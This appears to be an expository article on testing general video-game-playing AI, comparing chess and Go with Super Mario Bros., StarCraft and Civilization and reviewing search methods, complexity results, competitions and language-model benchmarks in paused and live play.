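# Testing General Video-Game-Playing Ability: What Super Mario Bros., StarCraft and Civilization Demand That Board Games Do Not

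## How video games differ from chess and Go

General video game playing is the ability to play many different video games competently, including unfamiliar ones that no designer prepared the player for. Researchers in artificial intelligence study it to find out whether a program's skill carries over from one task to another. The work grew out of earlier research on board games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the methods, traces that history from a chess procedure that Alan Turing proposed in 1952. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) to a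 superhuman level by playing against itself. The team used the same learning algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy of the program for each.

Chess and Go are convenient for a computer because both players see the whole board, they take turns, and the rules fit on a few pages. Many video games lack some or all of these features. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a Nintendo game from 1985, the player runs and jumps through levels full of enemies and pits. In *StarCraft*, a science-fiction war game that Blizzard released in 1998, the players gather resources, build bases and direct armies, all at the same time and without turns. In *Civilization*, a series that began in 1991, each player leads a people through hundreds of turns of settlement, research, trade and war. Togelius (2016) used these three games as examples in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, where he argued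 that classic board games exercise "only a very narrow range of human thinking skills". He chose *Super Mario Bros.* as an example of a game that requires quick reactions and visual understanding, *StarCraft* for dealing with incomplete information, and *Civilization* for very long-term planning.

### A game as a loop

Researchers describe a game as a loop between a player and an environment. The environment's *state* is the complete condition of the game at a given moment. At each step the player receives an *observation*, the part of the state the player can see, and chooses an *action*. The environment then enters a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones. In noughts and crosses, the state is the grid and whose turn it is, the actions are the empty squares, and the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with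 no reward before the game ends. Reinforcement learning trains a player by trial and error in this loop, making actions that lead to reward more likely.

Even in chess, two positions that look identical on the board can be different states. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists five items in a chess position: where the pieces stand, which side is to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides the right to castle), what the last move was (which decides whether a pawn may capture *en passant*), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (which matters for the fifty-move draw). A player who knows these five items needs no other history of the game, except to apply the rule on repeated positions, which Shannon left out for simplicity.

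A game has *perfect information* if every player can observe its complete state, and *partial observability* if a player sees only part of the state and must infer the rest. In strategy games, partial observability usually takes the form of a "fog of war", which covers the regions of the map where a player has no units. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test that runs on Freeciv, an open-source relative of *Civilization*, illustrates the difference. Its software can describe the same game state either with the facts about every civilization or as one civilization sees it through the fog.

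The *action space* is the set of actions available at one moment, and its size is also called the branching factor. Plaat puts it at around 35 in a typical chess position and around 250 in Go. The *horizon* is the number of decisions between an action and the outcome it affects. A long horizon makes it hard to work out which earlier decisions caused a win or loss, a problem called *credit assignment*. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), who opened *StarCraft II* to learning programs, give the example of a player who decides early which units to build and discovers only when the armies meet whether the decision was right. They offered two rewards for training. One was the result at the end of the game (+1, 0 or −1), and the other was a running score that counts resources, upgrades, units and buildings. The running score gives a program far more frequent feedback, but it correlates only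 partly with winning, so a program can learn to collect points and still lose.

### Five properties

*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) lists the main ways real-time strategy games differ from board games such as chess. Players act simultaneously and have very little time to decide, they see only part of the map, chance affects whether some actions succeed, and there are far more possible states and actions. The table below adapts that comparison to all three video games.

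| Property | Chess and Go | *Super Mario Bros.* | *StarCraft* | *Civilization* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible state | The whole position, for both players | A moving picture of one stretch of the level | A movable camera view, with fog of war | The explored part of the map, with fog of war |
| Turns | Players alternate and nothing changes while one thinks | None: enemies move while the player decides | None: all players act at once, and the state can change every 42 milliseconds | Turns, with time to think |
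| Action space | Small and discrete, about 35 moves in chess and 250 in Go | A few buttons, but the moment and length of each press matter | About 10⁸ single commands, or 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ combined orders | Many separate orders each turn, to cities, units, researchers and diplomats |
| Rules that allow simulation | Short and exact | Physics inside the program, which the player has to predict | Inside the program, with some chance and an unseen opponent | Inside the program, with chance and several rivals |
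| Goal | Checkmate, or more territory | Reach the end of the level in time, while weighing risks and rewards on the way | Destroy all the opponent's buildings | Six different ways to win in *Civilization VI* |

The two figures for *StarCraft*'s action space differ because Vinyals and colleagues counted the commands a person could give next with the mouse and keyboard, one at a time, whereas Ontañón and colleagues considered a program that gives orders to all its units at once. A player in mid-game controls between 50 and 200 units, and if each has about ten sensible options, there are roughly 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations. Ontañón and colleagues also estimate that a chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, whereas a 25-minute game of *StarCraft* runs for about 36,000 frames, and a player could in principle act in any of them.

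A program may face only some of these difficulties, depending on how researchers connect it to the game. The first *StarCraft II* environment supplied layers of map data (terrain height, unit type, ownership and so on) instead of the screen image. In the team's experiments, the program acted once every eight frames, or about 180 times a minute, the pace of an intermediate human player. *CivBench* (2026), a test of language models in *Civilization VI*, delivers the game state as structured text and takes commands through software calls. The software that feeds a model the game state, stores its notes and carries out its actions is usually called a *harness*. Some tests of real-time games also stop the game while the model thinks, which is called *paused play*. A program may therefore play *StarCraft* or *Civilization* without visual perception, or play a real-time game without time pressure.

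### One step of tree search

Chess programs choose their moves by *tree search*: they simulate sequences of future moves and compare where these lead. Shannon illustrated the method with a position in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so that nine positions can arise. The program gives each of the nine a score, positive if White stands better. In Shannon's rough formula a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and for freedom of movement. Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White. After White's first move the worst reply leaves a score of +1, after the second −7, and after the third −6. White therefore plays the first move. In symbols, White chooses the move *i* that achieves

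max over *i* of ( min over *j* of *f*(*i*, *j*) ),

where *j* is Black's reply and *f* is the score of the position that results. The name of the procedure, *minimax*, comes from this alternation.

A deeper search repeats the two steps, and the number of positions grows quickly. With about 30 legal moves per side, one move each by White and Black gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ variations for a complete game of 40 moves. So the program stops after a few moves and relies on the score. AlphaZero kept the general scheme but replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network trained to evaluate positions and suggest promising moves. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues still gave it the exact rules of each game, which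 served as a *forward model*, a simulator that returns the state that follows from a given action.

A search of this kind needs a known starting position that doesn't change while it runs, a manageable number of moves, a forward model, and an informative score for the positions where it stops. The three video games each fail to meet different requirements.

A player of *Super Mario Bros.* sees only a moving picture and has to work out which shapes are enemies, how fast they are moving and where a jump will land. Togelius lists predicting how enemies will move, and how the player's own character will run and jump, among the skills the game requires. Speed is less of an obstacle for a computer, since AlphaZero took only about 40 milliseconds per chess move during training, roughly one frame of *StarCraft*. Much of the difficulty also disappears if researchers supply a list of the objects on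 screen and a copy of the game engine to use as the forward model.

In *StarCraft*, fog hides much of the map, so the player does not know the full position from which a tree search would start. The opponent may be massing an army or building a second base, and each possibility would start a different search tree. Players therefore send out scouts, which has no counterpart in chess, where both players can see the whole board. Even without the fog, standard tree search would be impractical because a single step would still offer at least 10⁵⁰ combinations of orders. Ontañón and colleagues concluded that it could not be applied directly without some abstraction or simplification, and DeepMind's later *StarCraft* program AlphaStar relied on learning.

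*Civilization* also has fog, but it gives players time to think, so a search could at least begin. Scoring the positions where the search stops is harder. Shannon warned of a smaller version of this problem in chess. His formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when White has just taken a queen and seems far ahead but will lose a queen on the next move. Searching a little further, until the exchange is over, solves this. In *Civilization*, an investment in a city may take dozens of turns to pay off, and a score taken before then will favour a player who spent the money on soldiers instead. *SAGA* (2026), a system in which several language-model agents run one civilization together, treats the game as a problem with no feedback except a final score, and reports that city development was the first investment competing systems sacrificed.

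### Which games make a good test

Harder games are not necessarily better tests of general ability. Togelius (2016), in *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?*, proposed three criteria for choosing test games. The first is that the games should be well designed for human players. He argued that much of the fun of a game comes from learning it while playing, so a game that people enjoy probably keeps giving them something to learn. This criterion is the least secure of the three because it rests on a theory of why people have fun, and Togelius himself qualified it with "probably". It also favours the kinds of learning that people enjoy.

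The second criterion is a broad range of cognitive skills. Classical board games mainly require reasoning and planning, while video games can also require perception, timing, coordination and attention, and sometimes language and social skills.

Togelius considered the third the most important: the test should consist of more than one game, preferably games that the program's developer has never heard of. Otherwise developers fit their programs to the game with tricks that work nowhere else. He had watched this happen in a car-racing competition. In the first years the leading entries used artificial evolution to train a neural network that kept the car on the track. Later most of the best entries steered by simple hand-written methods and used learning only to memorise the shape of the track. The driving improved, but learning had a smaller part in it. Some methods developed for one game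 do work elsewhere. Togelius gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move from a large sample of simulated continuations and came out of work on Go, but proved useful far beyond it. Researchers now use the term *held-out game* for a game that they exclude from a system's development and training to test whether its skill generalises. Togelius also compared three existing collections of games (General Game Playing, the Atari-based Arcade Learning Environment and General Video Game AI) and preferred the last, though he warned that he had helped to design it.

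A collection of unfamiliar board games could meet the third criterion as well as any set of video games. The second criterion distinguishes video games only from "classical" board games, because many other board games are unlike chess.

### Board games that break the pattern

Backgammon has dice. A move no longer leads to one known position, so a program has to average over the possible rolls: if half of them lead to a position worth +1 and the other half to one worth −1, the move is worth 0. Formally, with no reward before the end of the game, the value of an action *a* in state *s* is

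Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*),

the probability of each next state multiplied by its value and added up. In chess one of the probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0. The change makes the tree wider but leaves the logic of search intact, and Plaat records that TD-Gammon, a program with a small neural network, reached world-champion level at backgammon decades ago. Both players can see everything on the board, so chance and hidden information are separate difficulties.

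In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent sees where a piece stands but does not learn its type until it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. They also explain that size is not the only difficulty. In chess the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position, but in Stratego a move's value depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong, but this works only if the player also advances strong pieces in the same way. An opponent who notices a fixed habit will exploit it, so good play has to be partly random.

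For a long time this kept programs from mastering Stratego. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) judged existing search methods unusable for the game and trained their program, DeepNash, without search. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches and took third place on the largest online Stratego platform. Sokota and colleagues later built Ataraxos, which uses a different form of search. A network predicts the hidden pieces from the play so far. The program then samples likely arrangements, plays out candidate moves under each, and shifts its choice towards those that do well. After training that cost a few thousand dollars, it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

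A related approach has succeeded in Generals.io, a real-time strategy video game played on a grid. Like Stratego, it hides information, since players see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, entirely by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only reward. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. For a program, Stratego has more in common with Generals.io than with chess, although Stratego and chess are both turn-based board games for two players.

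Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, differs from chess in another way. Players can see all the pieces, but they negotiate in ordinary language, then write their orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. They need allies to do well for long, and any ally may be lying. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers the other players' intentions from their messages and writes messages that suit its own plans. According to Meta, it scored more than twice the human average on an online Diplomacy site and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Diplomacy requires more of the social skills on Togelius's list than *Super Mario Bros.* does.

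*Civilization* is a video game, but it is turn-based, like chess. *CivRealm* (2024), a research environment modelled on it, has almost all the other features that chess lacks: hidden information, chance, negotiation, a number of players that changes during the game, and payoffs in which one side's gain need not be another's loss. A strong result in *CivRealm* is evidence about planning with incomplete knowledge, but testing reaction speed requires a real-time game such as *Super Mario Bros.*

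## Super Mario Bros.: acting in real time on a moving picture

*Super Mario Bros.* is a platform game, in which the player runs and jumps from one piece of ground to the next. Its most basic problem is getting Mario across a gap. The player has to find Mario and the gap on the screen, judge how fast he is moving, and decide when to press the jump button and how long to hold it. A longer press makes him jump higher and stay in the air longer.

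### One jump over a gap

Some round numbers show how these decisions depend on each other. Suppose Mario runs at 2.5 pixels per frame (a frame is one redrawing of the screen) and a full press keeps him in the air for 40 frames. He then travels 100 pixels. If the gap is 64 pixels wide, he can take off anywhere in the last 36 pixels before the edge, which he covers in about 14 frames. With speed *v*, time in the air *T* and gap width *w*, the number of frames in which a press will work is

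*T* − *w*/*v*.

If Mario is walking at 1.5 pixels per frame, the same full press carries him only 60 pixels, so he falls short no matter when he jumps, and the player should have started running earlier. A short tap that keeps him in the air for 20 frames also fails, even at a run.

A single picture does not show speed, so the player has to infer it by comparing one frame with the next. Because the screen scrolls, Mario may stay in the same place on it while the gap slides towards him. An enemy that walks half a pixel per frame moves 20 pixels during a full 40-frame jump, more than the width of a brick, so the player has to aim for a spot that will be clear when Mario lands.

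Some levels require much more of this than others. Togelius explains in the lecture slides *AI researchers* that on a very simple level, the player may only need to walk right and jump whenever something is in the way. Most levels of the original game require more. The player may have to watch how a group of enemies moves before slipping past, link several jumps together, or turn back from a dead end.

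### What a three-second answer costs

The game runs at 60 frames a second, so a frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. A model that takes 3 seconds to answer misses 3 × 60 = 180 frames. In the example above, Mario runs 450 pixels in that time. The screen is 256 pixels wide, so he has passed everything in the picture the model analysed by the time the answer arrives.

A player can make up for some delay by anticipating what will happen. People do this constantly because they need roughly a fifth of a second, or 12 frames, to react to what they see. But nobody can anticipate ground that has not yet appeared. If Mario is in the middle of the screen, the player sees 128 pixels in front of him, and Mario can run that distance in about 51 frames, or 0.85 seconds. A slower player could leave him standing still between decisions, but the enemies would keep moving and the level's timer would keep running.

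*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *response latency*, the time from the observation to the model's answer, from *action age*, the time from the observation to the moment the game applies the action. Action age is slightly longer when an answer has to wait for the next point at which the game accepts a command. It is the delay that matters, because whether a jump succeeds depends on where Mario is when the game applies the action.

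### The Mario AI competitions

The first programs to play Mario well faced almost none of this. In 2009 Togelius and Sergey Karakovskiy started a competition based on *Infinite Mario Bros.*, Markus Persson's open-source clone, which generates its own levels. Togelius, Shaker and colleagues (2013) report in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* that for every 40 milliseconds of game time, a program received a 22-by-22 grid of cells representing the area around Mario, along with a few extra facts, and returned one of 16 possible actions. The organisers removed all chance from the game and, as Togelius explains, also removed its real-time element so that the software could advance one step at a time. A 2007 iMac could run between 5 and 20 complete levels per second.

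Fifteen programs entered the first competition, and each played 40 levels. Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won with a program that cleared all 40. Several competitors used neural networks or artificial evolution, but none of their programs came close to those that relied on search.

Baumgarten used A*, a standard method for finding short routes. It keeps a list of unfinished plans and always extends the one with the lowest value of

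*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the time the plan has used so far and *h* is an optimistic estimate of the time it still needs. For Mario, *h* can be the distance to the right-hand edge of the view divided by his top speed. Say the edge is 20 steps away at a full run. After one step of running, *g* is 1 and *h* is 19, so *f* is 20. After one step of standing still, *g* is 1 and *h* is still 20, so *f* is 21. The search therefore explores running first, and considers waiting only if every running plan ends in a pit or an enemy.

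The search needs a forward model to predict where a plan ends, and Baumgarten had one because the game's code was public. His program used it to simulate the possible moves before making them. In Business Insider's *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*, Togelius recalled that the organisers were "a bit dismayed" to see the problem solved so easily.

For 2010 they added dead ends, where the path forks and the player cannot tell in advance which branch leads on. Suppose Mario has run ten steps into the wrong branch. Each step back to the left adds one to *g* and one to *h*, so by the time he is out, *f* has risen by 20. Before A* gets that far, it examines all the plans with a lower *f*, including many ways of jumping around in front of the wall. With 16 actions per step, there are about a trillion ten-step sequences, although many lead to the same place. Togelius and colleagues note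 that A* would find the way out given unlimited time, but in practice it timed out.

None of the nine programs entered that year cleared every level. The winner was REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon. Its high-level behaviour followed rules that an evolutionary algorithm had produced before the contest, and A* planned the movements to carry them out. REALM also won a separate track in which each program could practise a single level 10,000 times before its scored attempt. In that track, it kept adapting its rules as it played.

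The 2009 victory shows how strong search is when it has an exact simulator. The grid described Mario's surroundings and the code calculated his momentum, so Baumgarten's program did not have to find him in a picture or learn how momentum works. With chance removed, simulated jumps matched real ones exactly, so the program needed no margin for error and always jumped from the last pixel of a platform. People do not play like this. In 2012 the organisers showed about a hundred spectators videos of programs and people playing, and the most convincing program persuaded 26% of them that it was human. Spectators took hesitation, such as standing still or breaking off a move, as a sign that a person was playing.

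### Is Mario mathematically harder than chess?

Complexity theory offers a way to test whether Mario is mathematically harder than chess. It measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it applies to *generalised* games, in which a level or a board can be any size. *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues, 2012) proved that generalised *Super Mario Bros.* is NP-hard, which means that deciding whether Mario can finish a level is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

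Proofs of this kind use levels built from small arrangements of obstacles called gadgets. One gadget makes Mario choose between two paths, which stand for setting a logical variable to true or false. Each choice opens certain passages later in the level, and he can reach the end only if his choices together satisfy a logical formula. A fast method for solving every Mario level would therefore also solve every such formula quickly.

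Demaine, Viglietta and Williams sharpened the result in 2016. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) records that the game is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the level. The same work gives PSPACE as the usual class for one-player games without a limit on the number of moves, and EXPTIME, the problems solvable in exponential time, as the usual class for two-player games of this sort. Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. The opponent accounts for the difference, because a winning strategy in chess needs an answer to every reply, whereas a solution to a Mario level is one sequence of moves. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, so by this measure generalised chess is at least as hard as generalised Mario.

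*PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* (2024) extended the hardness results to more of the series. Some later Mario games are computationally harder than chess. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (MIT Hardness Group, Ani and colleagues, 2024) proved that several of the newer games are undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every possible level, whether a player can finish it. The levels in the proof contain counters that can reach any number, which is enough to imitate a general-purpose computer.

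The 1985 game and its successors thus fall on opposite sides of chess in computational complexity, although playing them takes much the same skill. The theorems concern enormous levels designed as puzzles, and they assume a player who knows the whole level and never mistimes a press. The real game has 32 fixed stages, and their difficulty lies mostly in perception and timing, which the theorems leave out.

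### Language models with the clock stopped

A language model that plays Mario usually has no simulator, so it has to predict the result of each jump itself. In *Orak*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on 12 popular video games, including *Street Fighter III*, *Pokémon Red* and *StarCraft II*. They scored each game as a percentage of the maximum and had three human novices play for comparison.

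For Mario, they used a considerably simplified version of the original game's first stage. Their harness found each object by matching known image patterns and gave the model a text list of the objects' coordinates. Mario always moved to the right. At each step, the game paused while the model chose a jump level from 0 (keep walking) to 6 (the highest jump). The score was the share of the distance to the flag that Mario covered before he died, averaged over 20 attempts of at most 100 decisions each.

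The novices scored 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 38.0, and GPT-5 scored 31.6, no better than the 31.8 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The ranking near the top means little because scores varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 14 points for Gemini. The gap between the models and the novices is far too large to be noise, and only Mario showed such a gap. In ten of the other eleven games the best model equalled or beat the novices, and in the eleventh, the card game *Slay the Spire*, it was one point behind.

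Neither slow answers nor misread images can explain this, since the game waited and the models received coordinates. Park and colleagues observed that most models misjudged the curved path of Mario's jumps, so he hit obstacles or enemies. Asking a model to review its previous action helped a little, raising GPT-4o's score from 29.6 to 32.3. When Mario was stuck in front of a pipe, for example, the model could work out that the last jump had been too low and choose a higher one.

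GPT-4o's score fell from 34.1 to 27.1 when it received screenshots instead of coordinates, and Gemini's fell from 38.0 to 28.5. Gemini did best, at 40.9, when it received both.

The team also tested whether skills transfer between games. They trained two small models on records of stronger models playing ten of the games, then tested them on Mario, which they had left out of the training. Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 18.7 to 26.7, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 31.8 to 34.4. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned decision-making habits that carry over to other games. The gains may also have come from giving valid commands more reliably, which accounted for much of the improvement in the training games and would help in Mario too.

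### With the clock running

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) set a much stricter test. It used ten Game Boy and MS-DOS games, mostly from the 1990s, and kept three of them secret so that developers could not prepare for them. The games ran in real time. A model received only the screen images, a description of the controls and the objective, and its own notes, with no maps, visual aids or data from the game's memory. To measure progress, software compared the screen with images from YouTube walkthroughs and recorded the furthest checkpoint the model had reached. The practice set includes a Mario game, *Super Mario Land*, but the platformer in the main test is *Kirby's Dream Land*.

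Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, completing only 0.48% of each game. Zhang and colleagues found that by the time a model answered, the situation had often changed so much that its action no longer made sense. They therefore created VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses the game while the model responds. The best average on that version was 1.6%.

Gemini's average is about three times higher in the Lite version only because it is taken over three games instead of ten. In both versions, Gemini reached one checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8% of the game. Pausing helped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which went from 0% to 4.8% on that game. Llama 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at zero, and no model reached a checkpoint in *Doom II* or *Zelda: Link's Awakening* in either version. Zhang and colleagues report that play improved visibly even where the score did not.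 With one run per game and such widely spaced checkpoints, the scores are a poor measure of how much delay hurts play.

These results are better evidence that delay was not the only problem. In *Zelda*, the models correctly identified that the exit was at the bottom of the room, but then kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing. Zhang and colleagues also wrote three simple exercises. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked on all ten targets in the first, but no model completed more than one of ten tasks that involved dragging a marker along a path, and the best model completed eight of ten mazes. One of the researchers completed all three exercises through the same interface.

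Models from 2026 get further when the game pauses for their answers, which makes the effect of time pressure easier to measure. Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, and ran the same tasks paused and live. In the Mario tasks, the harness reads the positions of objects from the game's memory and describes them in text, and the model replies with a plan of button presses. Mario has three lives, and a score of 100 means he got 3,200 pixels into the level. In live play, the game advances at 10 frames a second, and the last button presses continue until a new answer arrives.

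They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, with Jev, a "decision model" that rates a list of given options instead of composing a reply. The table gives each model's average Mario score over ten tasks.

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 48.20 | 29.31 |
| Live, 10 frames a second | 6.20 | 21.78 |
| Live, 1.5 times as fast | 6.20 | 19.12 |
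| Live, twice as fast | 6.04 | 17.40 |

GPT-6.1-sol typically took 25 seconds to answer in Mario, or about 250 frames at this clock and 1,500 at the original speed of 60 frames a second. Its live score corresponds to about 200 pixels, less than the width of one screen. Running the game faster made almost no difference because the answers were already far too late. Jev typically answered in one second, and its live score was about a quarter lower than its paused score. The paused score of 48.20 is not directly comparable with the 38.0 in *Orak* because the levels, controls and number of lives differed.

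Answering quickly is not enough for a high score either. Open-Jev-2B, another decision model, typically answered in under a second but scored 5.08 in live Mario, below even GPT-6.1-sol. The best live score among the 13 models tested was 22.60.

Pan and colleagues then tried to combine a slow model's reasoning with a fast model's timing. Between attempts, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested alternatives in paused games and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then played alone with these instructions. Its live Mario score rose from 21.78 to 25.02, and its average over all six types of game rose from 13.51 to 24.19. After a second round of instructions, Jev played Mario worse on the tasks reserved for checking, so the team discarded that round for Mario.

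### Does a paused platformer still test what a platformer tests?

Testers often pause the game while the model chooses its next action. The benchmark lmgame-Bench also pauses its Mario levels until the model answers, and testers paused *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game, during a language model's run. Fully live trials are rarer, but Hao AI Lab ran one with Mario in February 2025. Claude 3.7 did better in it than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to TechSpot.

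The argument for pausing the game is that response time depends partly on equipment. The delays in RealtimeBench include network time, and better hardware can make the same model answer faster without improving its judgment of a jump. Pausing also leaves most of the difficulty of jumping a gap in place. The model still has to work out where Mario is, how fast he is going and how long to hold the button, and the physics after it commits to a jump are unchanged. *Orak* shows that this alone defeated every model it tested. In a live test, models could also have failed by answering late, and nobody could have told whether a late answer or a bad jump had killed Mario.

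The argument against pausing the game is that it can change which system looks better. GPT-6.1-sol led Jev by 19 points in Mario with pauses but trailed it by more than 15 in live play. In the other five types of game, it led in four with pauses and trailed in all five in live play.

Anyone who chose between the two models by their paused scores would therefore pick the worse live player. Pausing also removes the decision of how long to think, which is part of the game. A live player has to weigh making a rough jump now against making a more careful one too late. Human players list "tool-assisted" runs, in which someone advances the game frame by frame, separately from runs played live.

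The effect of a delay also depends on the commands a model can give. In Bird, a game of flying through gaps between pipes, Jev scored 6.93 paused and 7.07 live. The model chooses a schedule of wing flaps, which continues while it works on the next answer. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the delay had so little effect, though they did not test the idea separately.

A low score in paused play is strong evidence that a model cannot plan the jumps, because it had no time limit. A high score shows that it can plan them, but only a live run can show that it can play the game. The result of a live run has to include the clock speed. Jev typically takes one second to answer, during which about 10 frames pass in RealtimeBench and about 60 would pass on the original console.

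## StarCraft: deciding with hidden information

The enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* follow fixed patterns, and whatever can hurt Mario in the next half-second is usually on the screen. A *StarCraft* player faces an opponent who makes plans out of sight and changes them after scouting. Playing well therefore depends on guessing, in real time, what the opponent is doing.

### How a match unfolds

In the usual competitive form, two players start in different parts of a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research into stronger units. The player must also keep building structures that raise the limit on the number of units, because a player who reaches the limit cannot produce more units until the next structure is finished. A player who loses every building loses the match.

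Players choose one of three races. Terrans are humans who can repair their machines, Zerg are a swarm that breeds quickly, and Protoss have expensive units with shields that recharge.

Early in the match, every purchase is a bet on what the opponent will do. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a price list in which a Nexus, the main building of a Protoss base, costs 400 minerals. The same money would buy two gateways, which train soldiers, and a pylon, which raises the unit limit. A player who buys a second Nexus collects more minerals for the rest of the match but has a smaller army for the first few minutes. An opponent can exploit this with a *rush*, an attack that comes before the investment has paid off.

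Scouting through the fog takes a worker or a cheap soldier, and it also takes the player's attention. The screen shows only part of the map, so a player who spends ten seconds steering a scout around the enemy base leaves the minerals gathered in that time unspent at home. Dividing attention is harder during a battle, when soldiers, workers and factories all need orders at once.

### Inferring a plan from an empty site

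Suppose a player knows from experience that 30% of opponents rush. A scout reaches the place where the opponent would normally build a second base and finds nothing there. At this point in the match, the scout would see no second base in 90% of games against a rusher but in only 20% of games against anyone else. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a rush:

*P*(rush | no base seen) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

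In 100 such games, 30 opponents would rush, and 27 of them would have no visible second base. Of the 70 who would not rush, 14 would also have no visible second base. So 27 of the 41 opponents without a visible second base would be rushing, or about 66%. If the scout does find a second base, the probability of a rush falls to about 5%, or 3 of 59 opponents.

In a real match these numbers are harder to estimate. The opponent may have built the second base somewhere unusual, or may kill the scout before it arrives. An empty site is weaker evidence at two minutes than at five. A second look soon after the first adds little, because whatever hid the base the first time probably still hides it. An opponent who expects the scout can also start a building as a decoy and cancel it once the scout has gone.

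### Plans that beat each other in a circle

How much it helps to know the opponent's plan depends on how the plans fare against each other. The table shows the row player's chance of winning, in per cent, for each pair of plans, using invented but plausible numbers.

| | Opponent rushes | Opponent defends | Opponent expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| **Defend** | 70 | 50 | 40 |
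| **Expand** | 20 | 60 | 50 |

A rush beats an expansion because the attack arrives before the new base has earned back the resources spent on it. Defence beats a rush, and expansion beats defence because the defender has spent resources guarding against an attack that never comes.

These numbers can be used to estimate the value of scouting. Suppose it is too late for the player to rush, and the opponent is either rushing or expanding. If the chance of a rush is 30%, defending wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% of games and expanding wins 41%, so a player without a scout should defend. A player with a scout can defend after finding no new base and expand after finding one, which wins about 53% of games. Scouting therefore adds about four percentage points, minus the effect of lost mining and attention.

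The circle also causes trouble for programs that learn by playing against themselves. Suppose the first version always rushes, and each later version is trained only to beat the one before it. The second learns to defend, the third to expand, and the fourth to rush. Progress looks steady because each version beats the previous one, yet the fourth is the same as the first. The third would lose 80% of its games to the first, which it never played in training.

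As in Stratego, a good player mixes plans at random. With the numbers in the table, the safest mixture is to rush one-sixth of the time, defend half the time and expand one-third of the time. Every plan wins exactly 50% of games against this mixture, so an opponent gains nothing from knowing the proportions. Game theorists call such a mixture a *Nash equilibrium*. A program can get close to it through *fictitious self-play*, in which each new version of the program trains against all the earlier versions instead of only the latest.

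### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar was DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem for the full game of *StarCraft II*. In December 2018 an early version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, though TLO was not playing his usual race. DeepMind announced the results the following month in *AlphaStar* (2019). A more restricted version reached the top league of the public ladder later in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

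A neural network was first trained to imitate people. Using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, it learned to predict each player's next action from everything that player had seen so far. A memory component let what a scout had seen influence decisions after fog covered the area again. The network also received a summary of the strategy in each recorded game, including the first 20 buildings and units, which helped it learn many different plans instead of an average of them. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players.

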